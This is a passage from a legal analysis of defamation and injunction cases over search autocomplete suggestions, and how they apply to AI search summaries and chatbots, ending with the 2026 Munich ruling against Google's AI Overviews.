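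At the hearing on 21 February, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that artificial intelligence now produces poetry and polemics, that this went beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that it was not protected. He asked the lawyers to assume that this was right and moved on to YouTube's recommendations. On 18 May the Court sent the case back without ruling on Section 230. It had rejected a similar claim against Twitter under the anti-terrorism law the same day, and it thought the Gonzalez family's claim would probably fail for the same reasons.

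Gorsuch's remark is therefore not a precedent, and it applies less clearly to search summaries than to poetry. He took his list of verbs from subsection (f)(4), which describes software tools that a protected service may provide. One of those verbs is "digest", and Google could argue that an AI Overview digests web pages. But the list only helps define which services qualify for protection. The information must still come from someone else, and a summary can contain a claim that none of its sources made.

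Gray and Block think an AI Overview is closer to the Roommates.com menus than to O'Kroley's snippet, because Google paraphrases its sources and effectively becomes the speaker. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, are more cautious and argue that the answer depends on how a system is built. A program that only quotes web pages has a better claim to protection than one that writes its own sentences. Given the Texas list, a program that only quotes might reproduce both entries with the dots between them, while one that writes its own sentences might say that Colin O'Kroley was accused of indecency with a child, even though no one in Texas had written that.

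## Have courts ordered changes to suggestions that defamed nobody?

Most of the claimants so far wanted a search engine to stop showing defamatory suggestions about them. A few people and organisations have sued over suggestions that were true, or that concerned no particular person, because of some other harm. These cases bear more closely on product design, since the claimants often asked for broader changes than the removal of one phrase. Courts have seldom ordered such changes, but France's highest civil court held that judges could, and India's Supreme Court told search companies to devise their own.

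An order can cover a phrase, a list or a process. If Jane Doe won her case, a court could choose among these:

| What the order covers | Example | How a judge could check it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phrase | Stop suggesting "jane doe fraud" | Type her name and look | "jane doe fraudster" |
| A list | Stop suggesting any of 20 listed words after her name | Type her name and look for each word | "jane doe ponzi", if "ponzi" is not listed |
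| A process | Set up a procedure to find and remove false accusations | Examine the company's procedure and its results | Whatever the procedure overlooks |

R.S. in Germany and Bruno L. in France both obtained orders about particular phrases.

### A true phrase about a former employer

Ren Jiayu, a human resources specialist, worked briefly for a company in Wuxi known as Taoshi Education. According to Yan Meining (2016), in an essay on the website of the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK, he left after finding that many people online called it a fraud or even a cult. Other employers then turned him down. Ren blamed Baidu, China's largest search engine, which offered phrases such as "Taoshi Education Ren Jiayu" to people who searched for his name. These phrases were "related searches", which Baidu compiles from users' queries, as it does autocomplete suggestions, though Low (2016), in *Right to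 be forgotten denied in the Chinese court*, calls them autocomplete words.

Ren asked for an order to stop six phrases from appearing when someone searched for his name. Three combined his name with the company's, and three were variants of the name of the company's learning method. The Haidian court in Beijing dismissed his claim in July 2015, and the Beijing No. 1 Intermediate Court upheld the dismissal in December.

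The courts found no harm to Ren Jiayu's reputation because the phrases were not insulting and he had worked for the company. They also rejected his claim for misuse of his name. In an article on search engines and "algorithm infringement", He Lixin, Peng Kai and Liu Jingyi (2020) report that this was because Baidu's software treated "Ren Jiayu" as a mere string of characters. They object that a phrase's meaning depends on how a reasonable reader understands it, regardless of how the software processes it.

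That left the "right to be forgotten", which the European Court of Justice had recognised in 2014. It can require a search engine to stop listing outdated or irrelevant information about a person, even if it is true. Chinese law had no such right, so the trial court asked whether Ren's interest deserved protection anyway. According to Yan, Ren had to show that no existing right covered the interest, that it was legitimate and that it needed protection. He met only the first condition. The job was recent, and the judges thought his future students and clients had good reason to know about it. They also declined to rule that Taoshi had a bad reputation, particularly because Ren might be competing with it.

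Ren would probably have lost in Germany too, since the BGH treated the falsity of the connection as decisive. But the Beijing judges also excused Baidu because its process was automatic, and that reasoning would defeat stronger claims. He Lixin and colleagues describe an earlier case in which Baidu's related searches for the pipe manufacturer Jinde included "Jinde swindler". The Haidian court held Baidu liable for leaving the phrases up after a lawyer's letter. The Intermediate Court reversed the decision, saying that such phrases carry no real praise or blame and that Baidu did not control how they arose. He Lixin and colleagues point out that the court treated the absence of fault as proof that there was no harm. Once Baidu had the letter, it also had full control over whether the phrases stayed up.

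China Justice Observer's *China's First Right to Be Forgotten Case* (2021) still described Chinese courts as unsupportive of such requests. He Lixin and colleagues were more hopeful, because the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 lets people demand the deletion of personal information. In the draft that Yan quotes, however, that right applied only if a company had collected or used the information unlawfully or in breach of an agreement, which Ren would still have had to prove.

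A more recent case in Taiwan shows that removing one exact phrase may leave variants in place. A heart doctor complained that Google's suggestions paired his name with a dead celebrity's, which led people to think he had treated her and hinted at a link with her death. In May 2023 he received an email signed by the "Google team" saying that the pairing was gone, but he found that it still appeared with a space between the two names. He then asked a court to order the removal of three phrases and any others linking him to her, and to require measures to stop them returning. The Shilin District Court (2025) dismissed the claim because he had sued Google's Taiwanese company and not Google LLC, the American company that runs the search engine. The court did not consider how wide such an order could be.

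### Three words that led to pirated music

In February and March 2010 the French record producers' association, SNEP, had a bailiff document what Google suggested after the names of singers, songs and albums. The suggestions regularly included "torrent", a file-sharing method, and "Megaupload" and "Rapidshare", two file-storage sites. All three could lead users to pirated recordings.

According to Wolters Kluwer's *Google Suggest*, SNEP relied on a 2009 provision, article L. 336-2 of the Intellectual Property Code, rather than trying to hold Google liable as a host. The provision allows a court to order measures against anyone who can help prevent or stop copyright infringement, so SNEP did not have to prove that Google had infringed anything.

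The Paris court of first instance rejected the request in September 2010, and the appeal court agreed in May 2011. The appeal judges reasoned that the three services also had lawful uses, that infringement occurred only if a user chose to download a protected recording, and that the files would remain available whatever Google suggested.

The Cour de cassation, the highest court, disagreed in *Arrêt n° 832 (pourvoi n° 11-20.358)* of 12 July 2012. It held that Google's service systematically steered users towards sites with unauthorised recordings and so offered them the means to infringe. The court said that removing the suggestions would make those sites harder to find, and that a measure did not have to be completely effective. The second point is convincing, because no court could order anything under the article if a measure had to work perfectly. It also answers Google's frequent argument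 in defamation cases that users can type the phrase themselves.

The court's description of the software is harder to reconcile with its later ruling on insult. In 2012 it said the suggestions steered users "systematically", but in June 2013, when Google's intention mattered, it called the same feature's results random.

SNEP had asked Google to delete the three words from all suggestions on google.com or, failing that, to stop adding them to the names of artists, albums and songs. The judgment refers to removing the association between the words and the queries, so Soulier Avocats' *Google Suggest, a tool that can lead internet users to the path* reads it as supporting only the narrower request. That request affects users less, since "torrent" is also the French word for a mountain stream. But it is harder to implement than a complete ban on the three words, because Google would have to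 recognise every query that named a musician, including bands such as Air and Phoenix, whose names are also ordinary words.

The Cour de cassation only set aside the appeal judgment and sent the case to the Versailles appeal court for a new decision, although Soulier Avocats also writes as if it had ordered the deletion. IBTimes UK reported at the time that Google was already keeping terms such as "torrent" out of autocomplete, so it had less to lose.

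On the same day, the court ruled that Google did not have to keep certain films and a photograph from reappearing unless it received a fresh notice. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court thought such an order would impose a general duty to monitor content and a block of unlimited duration. EDRi's *French Supreme Court* (2012) called the day's rulings "somewhat contradictory". A ban on three words would also have no end date. The main difference is that Google can drop known words without inspecting anyone's files, but would have to examine new uploads to spot a film.

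### "Juif" after the names of public figures

French users often searched Google for whether a politician or actor was Jewish, so it often suggested "juif" (Jewish) after famous names. JTA's *French groups drop suit against Google* (2012) gives Rupert Murdoch as an example. SOS Racisme, the French Union of Jewish Students and other anti-racism groups sued Google in April 2012.

Calling someone Jewish is not defamatory, and for some of the people concerned it was true. The groups relied on a French law against classifying people by ethnicity. According to The Times of Israel's *Lawsuit dropped as Google reaches deal over ‘Jew’ searches*, a lawyer for SOS Racisme accused Google of creating "probably the biggest Jewish file in history". A court would have had to decide whether counting other people's searches about a man's origins amounts to keeping a record of his origins. The argument has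 some force, because an anti-Semite could use the suggestions much as he would use a file, even though they were often wrong.

No court decided the question, so the case gives no authority for an order of any kind. The groups dropped it in June 2012 after court-ordered mediation, and both sides kept the terms confidential. Google promised to work with the groups against racism and anti-Semitism but did not say whether it would change autocomplete. The groups objected to a pattern across hundreds of names, so removing "juif" after one name would have done little for them. They would have needed a ban on the word after any person's name, or a general rule about ethnicity and religion.

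### India's list of blocked searches

Some Indian parents abort female fetuses. To prevent this, a 1994 statute bans prenatal tests to find out a child's sex. Section 22 also bans advertising such tests, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. In 2008 Sabu Mathew George, a public health specialist, asked the Supreme Court to make Google, Yahoo and Microsoft comply with it.

By January 2015 the Indian government had listed 20 search terms, including "sex selection procedure" and "sex determination using scanner". In *Sabu Mathew George vs Union Of India And Ors* (2015), the court for the time being banned only advertisements and postponed the question of wider blocking.

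In 2016 the government asked the companies whether they would block autocomplete for searches about sex selection. Google and Microsoft replied that section 22 covered only commercial advertising, and Microsoft added that the section did not extend to autocomplete. All three companies still agreed to restrict their suggestions. Google promised to keep terms directly about prenatal sex selection out of suggestions and related searches on its Indian site, and to add new variants to its list as they appeared. Microsoft promised to restrict the terms on the government's list for users in India by the end of the year, but wanted the government to supply any additions. Because the companies gave these undertakings, the judges did not have to decide whether a suggestion can be an advertisement.

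The court's order of 19 September in *Sabu Mathew George v. Union of India & Ors* (2016) also reproduces a "proposed list of words" with 42 entries. The government's lawyer explained that a search for any of them would trigger an "auto block", and the user would see a warning and no results. Blocking the search itself went much further than removing suggestions. Many entries were plainly commercial, such as "gender selection kits", but the list also included "prenatal diagnostic", even though the 1994 statute expressly permits prenatal tests for genetic disorders.

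The companies offered to block wording not on the list once someone reported it. The judges found this "difficult to accept" and directed the companies to introduce an "in-house procedure/method" for blocking it within a reasonable time.

It also rejected the notice rule that the BGH had adopted for R.S. The difference is defensible because a company can judge "prenatal sex determination clinics" from the words alone, which it can't do with "R.S. Scientology". The BGH had also allowed for preventive filters in areas such as child pornography.

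The Supreme Court of India's *Dr. Sabu Mathew George Versus Union of India and others* (2017) reproduces later orders that required the government to appoint an agency to receive complaints from the public. As an interim arrangement, the search companies had 36 hours to delete whatever the agency reported. In February 2017 the court told each company to appoint an "In-House Expert Body" that would remove offending keywords on its own initiative and consult the agency in doubtful cases.

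Google had argued that people may read about murder and bombs even though both are illegal. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, likewise said in its *Statement of concern on the Sabu Mathew George Case* (2017) that the orders were undermining free expression online. The inclusion of "prenatal diagnostic" suggests that these objections had some merit. In April 2017 the judges relented somewhat, saying that people could still search for "Medical Tourism In India", although one result discussed sex determination, and that their orders restricted only material that broke section 22.

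At the last hearing, in December 2017, George's lawyer complained that the agency had not stopped the offending material. He cited Google's statement that it had rejected more than 428 million advertisements in 2014, mostly through its own checks rather than because of complaints. Google's lawyer answered that parts of this evidence were irrelevant because they did not relate to paid advertisements. The court did not settle the point. It told the companies to meet the agency and a government expert committee within six weeks and find a "solution", said it had no opinion on what that should be, and closed the case.

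The committee met the companies on 24 January 2018 to discuss stronger in-house blocking, according to the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's parliamentary answer, *Pre-Natal Sex Determination* (2018). George was free to bring a new case, but he would have struggled to show that a company had disobeyed an order to find an unspecified solution. The 36-hour deadline was much easier to enforce because it applied to a particular item and began when the agency reported that item.

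## How does generated text differ from a suggested phrase?

Courts that treated autocomplete leniently did so because users supply the phrases and nobody can check them all in advance. A language model composes its own sentences, so a ruling on suggested phrases may not apply to generated text.

Some scholars nevertheless think the older cases are a good guide. In *From autocomplete to ChatGPT*, Cetrola, Gray and Boichak (2025) review autocomplete disputes in Australia, Hong Kong and Germany and argue that they offer valuable lessons for AI search. In *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, Binns and Edwards (2024) describe search engines as "small language models", with queries as prompts and search results as outputs. How far the comparison holds depends on which facts the judges relied on.

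### One newspaper report, four results

Suppose a local newspaper correctly reported that a jury convicted the builder John Roe of fraud after the architect Jane Doe testified against him. No other web page contains both her name and the word "fraud". People who half remember the story search for the two together.

| | Suggestion | Search snippet | AI search summary | Chatbot without retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
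| What the user sees | "jane doe fraud" | "… of fraud after architect Jane Doe gave evidence …" | "Jane Doe is an architect with a fraud conviction", and a link to the report | "In 2019 Jane Doe pleaded guilty to defrauding a client", and an invented press quotation |
| Who supplied the words? | Earlier users | The newspaper | The model, after fetching the report | The model |
| What did the user type? | Her name | Her name, perhaps with "fraud" | Her name, perhaps with "fraud" | A question about her |
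| Does it state a fact about her? | Courts disagree | Yes, a true one | Yes, a false one | Yes, a false one |
| Who sees it? | Many people who type her name | Many people who run the search | Many people who run the search, though the wording may vary | Perhaps only the person who asked |
| What can the operator compare it with? | Past searches, which do not show whether it is true | The report | The report | Nothing the program has fetched |
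| Who else could she sue? | In practice, nobody | Nobody, but the report is true | Nobody, because the report is true | Nobody, unless a user repeats it |

The snippet's words all come from a true report, though a hasty reader might misunderstand them. The summary turns the same report into a false accusation, and the chatbot's accusation has no source.

### Who composed the accusation

The BGH let Google wait for complaints partly because damaging pairings arise only when users search in a certain way. That reason does not apply to the guilty plea, which no user or journalist ever wrote about. Henderson and colleagues give a real example in which ChatGPT 3.5 produced the false claim that one of them, the law professor Mark Lemley, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. They suggest the model may have linked him with misappropriation because he has written academic articles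 about trade secrets.

Courts that treated suggestions as the company's own content would find it easier to treat generated text the same way. Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH, held in 2016 that a search company is responsible for an algorithm it developed itself, so intermediary protection does not cover its suggestions. The same reasoning fits a company that trained its own model. The opposite view is harder to apply to generated text. In September 2011 the Munich appeal court rejected a claim over the suggestions "Betrug" (fraud) and "Abzocke" (rip-off) because, as Website Boosting reports, it thought Google was only reproducing other people's search behaviour. A chatbot's operator cannot give that reason when the chatbot mentions a guilty plea that nobody searched for.

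AI summaries are a mixed case because they often condense other people's pages accurately. If the newspaper had wrongly reported that Jane Doe was the fraudster, a summary repeating the claim would put the newspaper's accusation in the model's words. In English law, the accusation's origin makes little difference to whether the words are defamatory, since anyone who repeats a libel is in principle as responsible as its author. It matters more under a rule that protects intermediaries, because a court would have to decide whether rewording an accusation makes it the operator's own.

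The European protection for hosts fits generated text even less well than it fits suggestions. Husovec could at least argue that users provide their search terms and Google stores them, but a chatbot user provides only the prompt. Binns and Edwards quote Hacker and colleagues' observation that people who request information can hardly be said to provide it.

Binns and Edwards do find a close parallel in the English case about the "scam" snippet. Mr Justice Eady cleared Google because no person had reviewed the snippet and Google could not ensure that the words would never reappear. Both points also apply to ChatGPT. But Binns and Edwards consider the ruling a doubtful precedent even for search engines. They think it reflects an "automation fallacy", the belief that algorithms act on their own in unforeseeable ways, when their owners program and tune them for profit.

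This criticism has to be applied carefully to language models. OpenAI tunes ChatGPT to give useful answers and could not predict a particular falsehood about Jane Doe, just as Google could not predict the suggestion "jane doe fraud". But an AI company knows that its model will sometimes produce false statements about people, and it usually warns users about errors.

### Answers that readers believe

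Claimants in autocomplete cases had to persuade judges that a two-word phrase made a statement about them. A judge in Pinerolo, Italy, thought "arrestato" ("arrested") after a man's name was closer to a question than a statement. A defendant can't make that argument about a sentence that answers a user's question. In March 2023, the law professor Eugene Volokh asked ChatGPT about a public figure he calls R.R. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, ChatGPT answered that R.R. had pleaded guilty to wire fraud and supported this with an invented Reuters quotation.

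Invented evidence of this kind makes generated text more dangerous than a suggestion. Henderson and colleagues point out that the false statements read just like the true ones and even include made-up quotations from reputable sources. Someone who sees "jane doe fraud" has to run a search to find out what it means, and the results may clear her name. But someone who reads that she pleaded guilty, with a press quotation to support it, may see no reason to look further.

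AI companies can reply that they warn users not to trust the output. Volokh compares this to a hypothetical newspaper, the Daily Tattler, that prints a false allegation and labels it as rumour. He argues that under established American libel law, the paper could not escape liability by blaming readers for believing it. Binns and Edwards add that people pay for these services, that search companies build them into products with a good reputation, and that readers do not always know a model wrote the text. They concede that there is no conclusive evidence on how far people disbelieve language models, which matters in England because claimants there must show serious harm.

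In *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh considers the argument that AI companies should be protected because their output gives users a valuable first attempt at their research. He calls this perhaps the strongest argument for protecting them. It fits autocomplete better, because a suggestion is useful only if the user goes on to search, while many people ask a chatbot to avoid searching.

### Can words without an author defame anyone?

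The law professor Dan Burk raises a more basic objection in *Asemic Defamation, or, the Death of the AI Speaker* (2024), that AI output means too little to be defamatory. Grimmelmann, in *AI and Defamation*, calls Burk's the "most pungent" argument for this view. In a passage that Binns and Edwards quote, Burk says that language models make no attempt to fit their output to the real world, and concludes that the text appears to have no meaning except what a reader gives it.

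In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, the philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue more fully for a similar conclusion, that the output of language models has no literal meaning because the models lack the intentions that would give it one. In their example, when Sita says the ambiguous sentence "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention settles whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. They extend this point to all language, arguing that sounds and marks could follow endlessly many conventions, so a speaker's intention has to settle which one applies.

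Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita calls something a bat, believing it is the animal, while everyone else can see that it is sports equipment and assumes she means that. They think she has still said something false, because her intention determines what she said. Defamation law would decide her case differently, because a court would ask what her listeners reasonably understood. The BGH applied the same kind of test to "R.S. Betrug", and Burk accepts that readers find meaning in generated text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that people can acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge, from it. If so, people can also acquire false beliefs about Jane Doe from it, which harms her reputation.

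The theory would also give the suggestion "jane doe fraud" a better claim to meaning than the chatbot's detailed account of her guilty plea, because somebody typed the phrase and meant something by it, even if only as a question, while the account had no such person behind it. This is odd because the account could do her far more harm.

Burk's objection is stronger where liability depends on intention. The French Cour de cassation cleared Google of insult because it found no intention, so a French claimant who sued a chatbot's operator for insult might also lose and do better with a negligence claim, as Bruno L. did. The absence of a human author also complicates the American rules on fault. But courts can decide liability without philosophical agreement about machines. Grimmelmann notes in *The Defamation Machine* that the law already treats corporations, which are artificial persons, as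 capable of defamation.

Volokh (2023), in *Large Libel Models?*, focuses mainly on the company rather than the program. He argues that the company communicates the output, and that errors in it can be defamatory whether someone made a mistake in writing the text or in creating the technology that produced it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, supports this with a 1983 Georgia case in which a phone company was liable for a directory misprint that changed a repair shop's slogan from "Get it in gear" to "Get it in rear". The case is good evidence that a company can defame someone by accident, but it is less helpful on how careful an AI company must be, because a directory can be proofread before it is printed and a chatbot produces too many answers to check.

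A company that denies its AI output has meaning could also lose its free-speech defence. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, thinks the American constitution probably protects such output but leaves it subject to defamation law, as it does human speech. Binns and Edwards likewise find it hard to justify giving automated text constitutional value while denying that it can damage a reputation. In Bruno L.'s case, Google lost the protection of the press law and of Article 10 because it made a similar argument.

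### The user's question and the private answer

Chatbots usually answer questions, which favours their operators. The BGH objected that Google had offered "Betrug" to people who had typed only a name, whereas a user who asks "What crimes has Jane Doe committed?" has raised the subject of crime. If the user asks for a made-up story about her, the user is largely responsible for any accusation in it.

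However, an ordinary question doesn't supply the falsehood. Nobody who asked about Jane Doe's crimes told the chatbot that she had pleaded guilty in 2019. With search summaries, the operator may even have suggested the question. In the Munich case, the searches paired a company's name with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), and LG München I noted, and nobody disputed, that Google's own autocomplete had suggested the query.

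The other favourable feature is the small audience. Publication to one person is enough for a claim, but an answer that a single user reads and disbelieves does little harm. A chatbot's answer also lacks the feedback loop that keeps a suggestion at the top of the list, because one person reading it does not by itself make the next person more likely to see it. The answer can still spread if someone posts it online, where another AI system may find it.

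Small audiences for individual answers can add up. Suppose 1,000 people a week ask a chatbot about Jane Doe and one answer in 50 includes the guilty plea. Each week 20 people read a detailed false story, perhaps in 20 different versions. Far more people would see "jane doe fraud" at the top of a list, but these 20 have much more reason to believe what they read. If several of them are choosing an architect, she could lose more work than she would from the suggestion.

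Varying output also makes the error harder to find. R.S. discovered his suggestions by typing his name. If Jane Doe asked the chatbot about herself ten times, she would have an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and after 50 attempts the chance would still be 36%. The operator faces the same difficulty when it investigates her complaint. Binns and Edwards contrast this with a traditional database, where an engineer can test every possible input to see which ones return a particular person's data. A language model accepts any text as input and varies its answers, so testing cannot cover every case. This supports an operator's claim that it could not have found the error, but it also weakens the assumption that the victim will report it.

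### What the operator could check

The BGH thought advance checks would make autocomplete unworkable. An AI summary is different because the program has already fetched the newspaper report. A second program could compare the draft summary with the report and detect that the jury convicted John Roe, not Jane Doe. This check would take time and make some mistakes, and it would pass a summary that accurately repeated a false report. But it could catch falsehoods the model added, and a filter for autocomplete suggestions has no comparable way to do this.

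A chatbot without retrieval cannot look up a report. Its operator would have to add a search, or design the chatbot to decline questions about the criminal records of people it has little information on. Those people are also most at risk. Henderson and colleagues explain that models may rely on a statistical "best guess" about subjects that seldom appear in their training data.

Operators may also argue that people need their services to navigate the internet. Binns and Edwards think a similar concern influenced Eady, who wanted to protect search engines as a source of public information that a democratic society needs. The argument is weaker for suggestions, because people can search without them, and for AI summaries, because the ordinary results would still be there. The argument is stronger for a chatbot that someone uses in place of a search engine, but an invented guilty plea still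 doesn't give the public the information it needs.

### Whether the victim can sue anyone else

If the newspaper had falsely accused Jane Doe, she could sue it even if an AI summary had repeated the accusation. When the model adds the accusation itself, she has no author to sue. In this respect, generated text is more like a suggested phrase than a search result. The lack of any other remedy was one of the court's reasons for ruling against Google, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026).

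Sometimes a user publishes the output and becomes a possible defendant. Binns, a professor at Oxford, found that the website The Enlightened Mindset had quoted him on whether an AI-generated Hagrid might replace Robbie Coltrane in future Harry Potter films. He did not recall speaking to the site, which also gave his university as Cambridge. He and Edwards assume, without proof, that a language model invented the quotation. They think the website would be a poor target for a lawsuit because its owners may be abroad, hard to identify and short of money. Even if he won, an order against the website would not stop the model from producing the quotation again for someone else.

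## Do the German autocomplete rules cover AI search summaries?

The Munich Regional Court I held on 28 May 2026 that the German autocomplete rules do not cover AI search summaries. In case 26 O 869/26, LG München I (2026) issued an interim injunction against Google over false statements about two publishers in its AI Overviews. The judges declined to extend either the BGH's 2013 judgment on Google's autocomplete or a 2018 BGH judgment on its ordinary search results. Four days later, a Berlin court in a trademark case treated AI Overviews as only a new format for search results.

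The Munich judgment is closer to the 2013 ruling than it first appears. The BGH had also treated autocomplete suggestions as Google's own content, and the Munich judges did not decide whether Google has to do anything before someone complains.

### An answer that began with "yes"

The claimants were a Munich publishing house and an affiliated company that publishes books and magazines. The publishing house runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24. When someone typed that name into Google, autocomplete suggested "Betrugsmasche" (scam) as the next word. The publishers sued over what users saw if they accepted the suggestion, not over the suggestion itself.

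The LG München I judgment reproduces screenshots of two AI Overviews. The first, from 20 January 2026, opens with "Ja" (yes) and describes the shop as known for dubious business practices, especially subscription traps. It links two other companies to these practices, then lists features of the "alleged scam", followed by advice not to pay unjustified demands, to object by registered letter and to find a specialist lawyer. The second, from 26 January, also begins with "yes". It gives the name of one of the two companies as another name for the shop and describes unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls.

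The publishers said they had no connection to either company. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that was about someone else and did not mention the publishers.

On 2 February the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google, with a copy by email, and demanded that it stop. Google answered the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February the search still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews differed, and some included advice not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

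Google argued that it was at most an indirect infringer, because its search engine automatically displays other people's information, and so had to act only when notified of an obvious violation. It said the complaints had not shown one and that it could not know whether the publishers had links with the other companies. It also submitted bad reviews and forum posts in which customers complained of undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders and changes of name.

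### Why the summary counted as Google's own statement

To decide whether Google was a direct or an indirect infringer, the judges considered whose content the overview was, using the test from the BGH's 2018 ruling. Under that test, a search company that merely makes other people's pages findable is an indirect infringer at most. It is a direct infringer if the content is its own, which includes content it has adopted by visibly taking responsibility for it. Courts judge whether a company has adopted content from the viewpoint of a reasonable average user, and they should be slow to find that it has.

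The judges relied partly on the form of the text. The overview contained an answer to the question, a description of the supposed scam and advice on what to do about it, rather than a list of links with short extracts. No linked page had that structure or wording.

The judges gave more weight to the claims that no source contained. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies or accused them of switching between those names. The judges added that the law firm's article would hardly have appeared in a plain list of results, and certainly not as the first source. The court attributed the result to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

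These arguments do not cover the same cases. If an overview misstates a newspaper report by calling Jane Doe, a witness, a convicted fraudster, no source makes that claim, so it can only be Google's. If the newspaper had made the mistake and the overview had repeated it in new words, only the argument from form would help her. The court did not say whether form alone would have been enough. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) warns the law firm's clients that it might be, because courts may treat a thorough reworking of search results as the provider's own content even if the AI has invented nothing.

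Google also argued that the links beside the text showed users that the information came from third parties, and that users knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a false statement doesn't become lawful because readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already take this view of newspaper front pages, which many people read without opening the paper, and of teasers on news sites, provided the text makes sense by itself. The Paris judges in the Kriss Laure case had compared autocomplete suggestions to magazine covers for the same reason, but the comparison fits an AI summary better because the summary is a complete answer rather than two words.

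The Munich judges thought Google's argument also undermined the usefulness of its overviews, since an overview would save little time if users had to check every link. They noted that nothing in the text indicated it might be unreliable. A prominent warning would have answered that objection, but readers would still have seen a complete accusation.

### The 2018 ruling on search results

The claimants in the 2018 case objected to web pages that insulted them, apparently over their involvement in an internet forum. They wanted Google to stop listing the pages, install a filter against new ones and pay compensation. The BGH (2018) rejected every claim.

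The BGH held that the pages were not Google's content and that Google had not adopted them by adding them to its index. Google was at most an indirect infringer, so it had to act only on specific notice of an obvious violation. The court's examples of obvious violations include child pornography, calls for violence, hate speech and obvious cases of mistaken identity. The court feared that stricter duties would lead search companies to delete any page that drew a complaint, and deleting a link hides a whole page even if only one sentence in it is unlawful.

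According to LG München I, these reasons do not apply to an AI Overview. Google can check its own text against the source pages without contacting anyone. The BGH had also called search engines essential because the internet holds too much data for anyone to manage without them. The Munich judges answered that the ordinary list of links already solves that problem. Many users may find a summary convenient, but they can search without one. The risk of excessive deletion is also smaller than with links, since Google can remove a sentence from an overview and users can still find every page.

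The publishers might have won on their main complaint even under the 2018 rule, because Google's system had confused them with other companies and the BGH's list includes obvious mix-ups of people. Google could object that this mix-up was not obvious, since an article can leave out the publishers even if they are connected with the company it describes. But anyone at Google who opened the article would have seen that it didn't support the accusation.

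### What separates a summary from a suggestion?

The 2013 ruling was harder to distinguish from the AI Overview case because the BGH had already rejected the argument that Google merely passes on other people's words. The Munich judges acknowledged this, but said that an AI Overview goes well beyond a suggestion because it writes an answer rather than a question.

That contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the BGH had held that "R.S. Betrug" asserts a factual link between the man and fraud, which is already more than a question. An overview does make a much stronger accusation. Someone who sees Google's suggestion "Verlagshaus24 Betrugsmasche" may wonder whether the shop is a scam, and then read in Google's overview that it is. But the strength of an accusation mainly shows how much harm it can do, not why Google should have a wider duty to check an overview than a suggestion.

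The judges gave several other reasons for treating overviews differently, and most of them are stronger grounds for not applying the 2018 ruling than for not applying the 2013 one.

| Reason | Does it distinguish an overview from a search result? | Does it distinguish an overview from a suggestion? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's software composes the statement | Yes | Only by degree, since the BGH called suggestions Google's own content |
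| The accusation appears in no source | Yes | Partly, since users had typed the words about R.S. |
| Google can compare the text with its sources | Yes | Yes |
| People can search without the feature | Yes | No, since they can also search without autocomplete |
| The victim has nobody else to sue | Yes, if the AI invented the claim | No, since R.S. had nobody else to sue either |

The best reason to treat AI overviews differently from autocomplete is that an overview comes with the pages the AI drew on, so it can be checked against them. Google had nothing to check the suggestion "R.S. Scientology" against. A person with the law firm's article could have found the error in the overview in a few minutes. Google said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search engines unworkable, but LG München I found that it had neither explained nor substantiated this.

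Comparing the overview with its source would not help if the overview accurately repeated a newspaper's false accusation against Jane Doe. Google would know no more about her than about R.S., and the case for treating an overview more strictly than an autocomplete suggestion would depend on the overview's wording and persuasiveness.

The judges also worried that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, people would have no remedy against an invented claim that was not obviously false. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusation. This is a good argument against the 2018 requirement of obviousness, but not against the 2013 rule, which has no such requirement. R.S. also had nobody else to sue, but he could demand that Google act once he had told it about a suggestion. The judgment obscures this difference by describing both BGH rulings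 as limiting the duty to obvious violations.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood in the case "ordinary enough" but finds the theory of liability unusual. However, the BGH had already classified autocomplete suggestions as Google's own content in 2013. Its reason for leniency then, that nobody at Google was in a position to know, is harder to apply to a company that has the source pages in its system.

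### Must the publishers complain first?

A direct infringer normally has to stop whether or not anyone has complained. But in paragraph 45 of the judgment, the judges wrote that one might consider requiring Google to review an overview only after someone has pointed out that it may be unlawful. They did not need to decide this, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's form, and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. They did refuse to limit Google's duty to obvious violations.

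Whether Google is liable from the first display or only after notice would have mattered if it had removed the text on 3 February, the day after the complaint. If its duty begins with notice, Google would have met that duty, and a court would probably have refused an injunction. R.S. lost his claim over "Betrug" in 2014 because Google had breached no duty to review. If Google is liable from the first display, the publishers could still have demanded an undertaking not to repeat the statements, and probably their lawyers' fees. The difference between these rules is considerable for a company that shows vast numbers of overviews.

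The judgment therefore does not establish that Google must check every overview in advance. Its reasoning suggests such a duty, since the judges said Google could examine the statements, if necessary through "control mechanisms". But on these facts they only had to rule against a company that had received two complaints and was still showing a similar text eight days later.

### Which statements the court banned

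The publishers asked for an injunction against ten kinds of statement and got one for most of them. Google had to pay 80% of the court costs.

| Statement about the publishers | How the court classified it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They run scams or are known for dubious practices | Opinion based on a false connection | Banned |
| They have links with the two other companies | False statement of fact | Banned |
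| They lure customers into subscription traps | Opinion with no factual basis | Banned |
| The shop's owner sends bills after phone calls that never took place | Fact, taken from the article about another company | Banned |
| They demand payment from people who have paid, keep changing names, withhold digital content and ignore letters | Facts that Google had not shown to be true | Banned |
| They work with a debt collector | Fact, but not damaging enough for Google to have to prove it | Not banned |
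| They sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious way | In neither overview, according to the court | Not banned |

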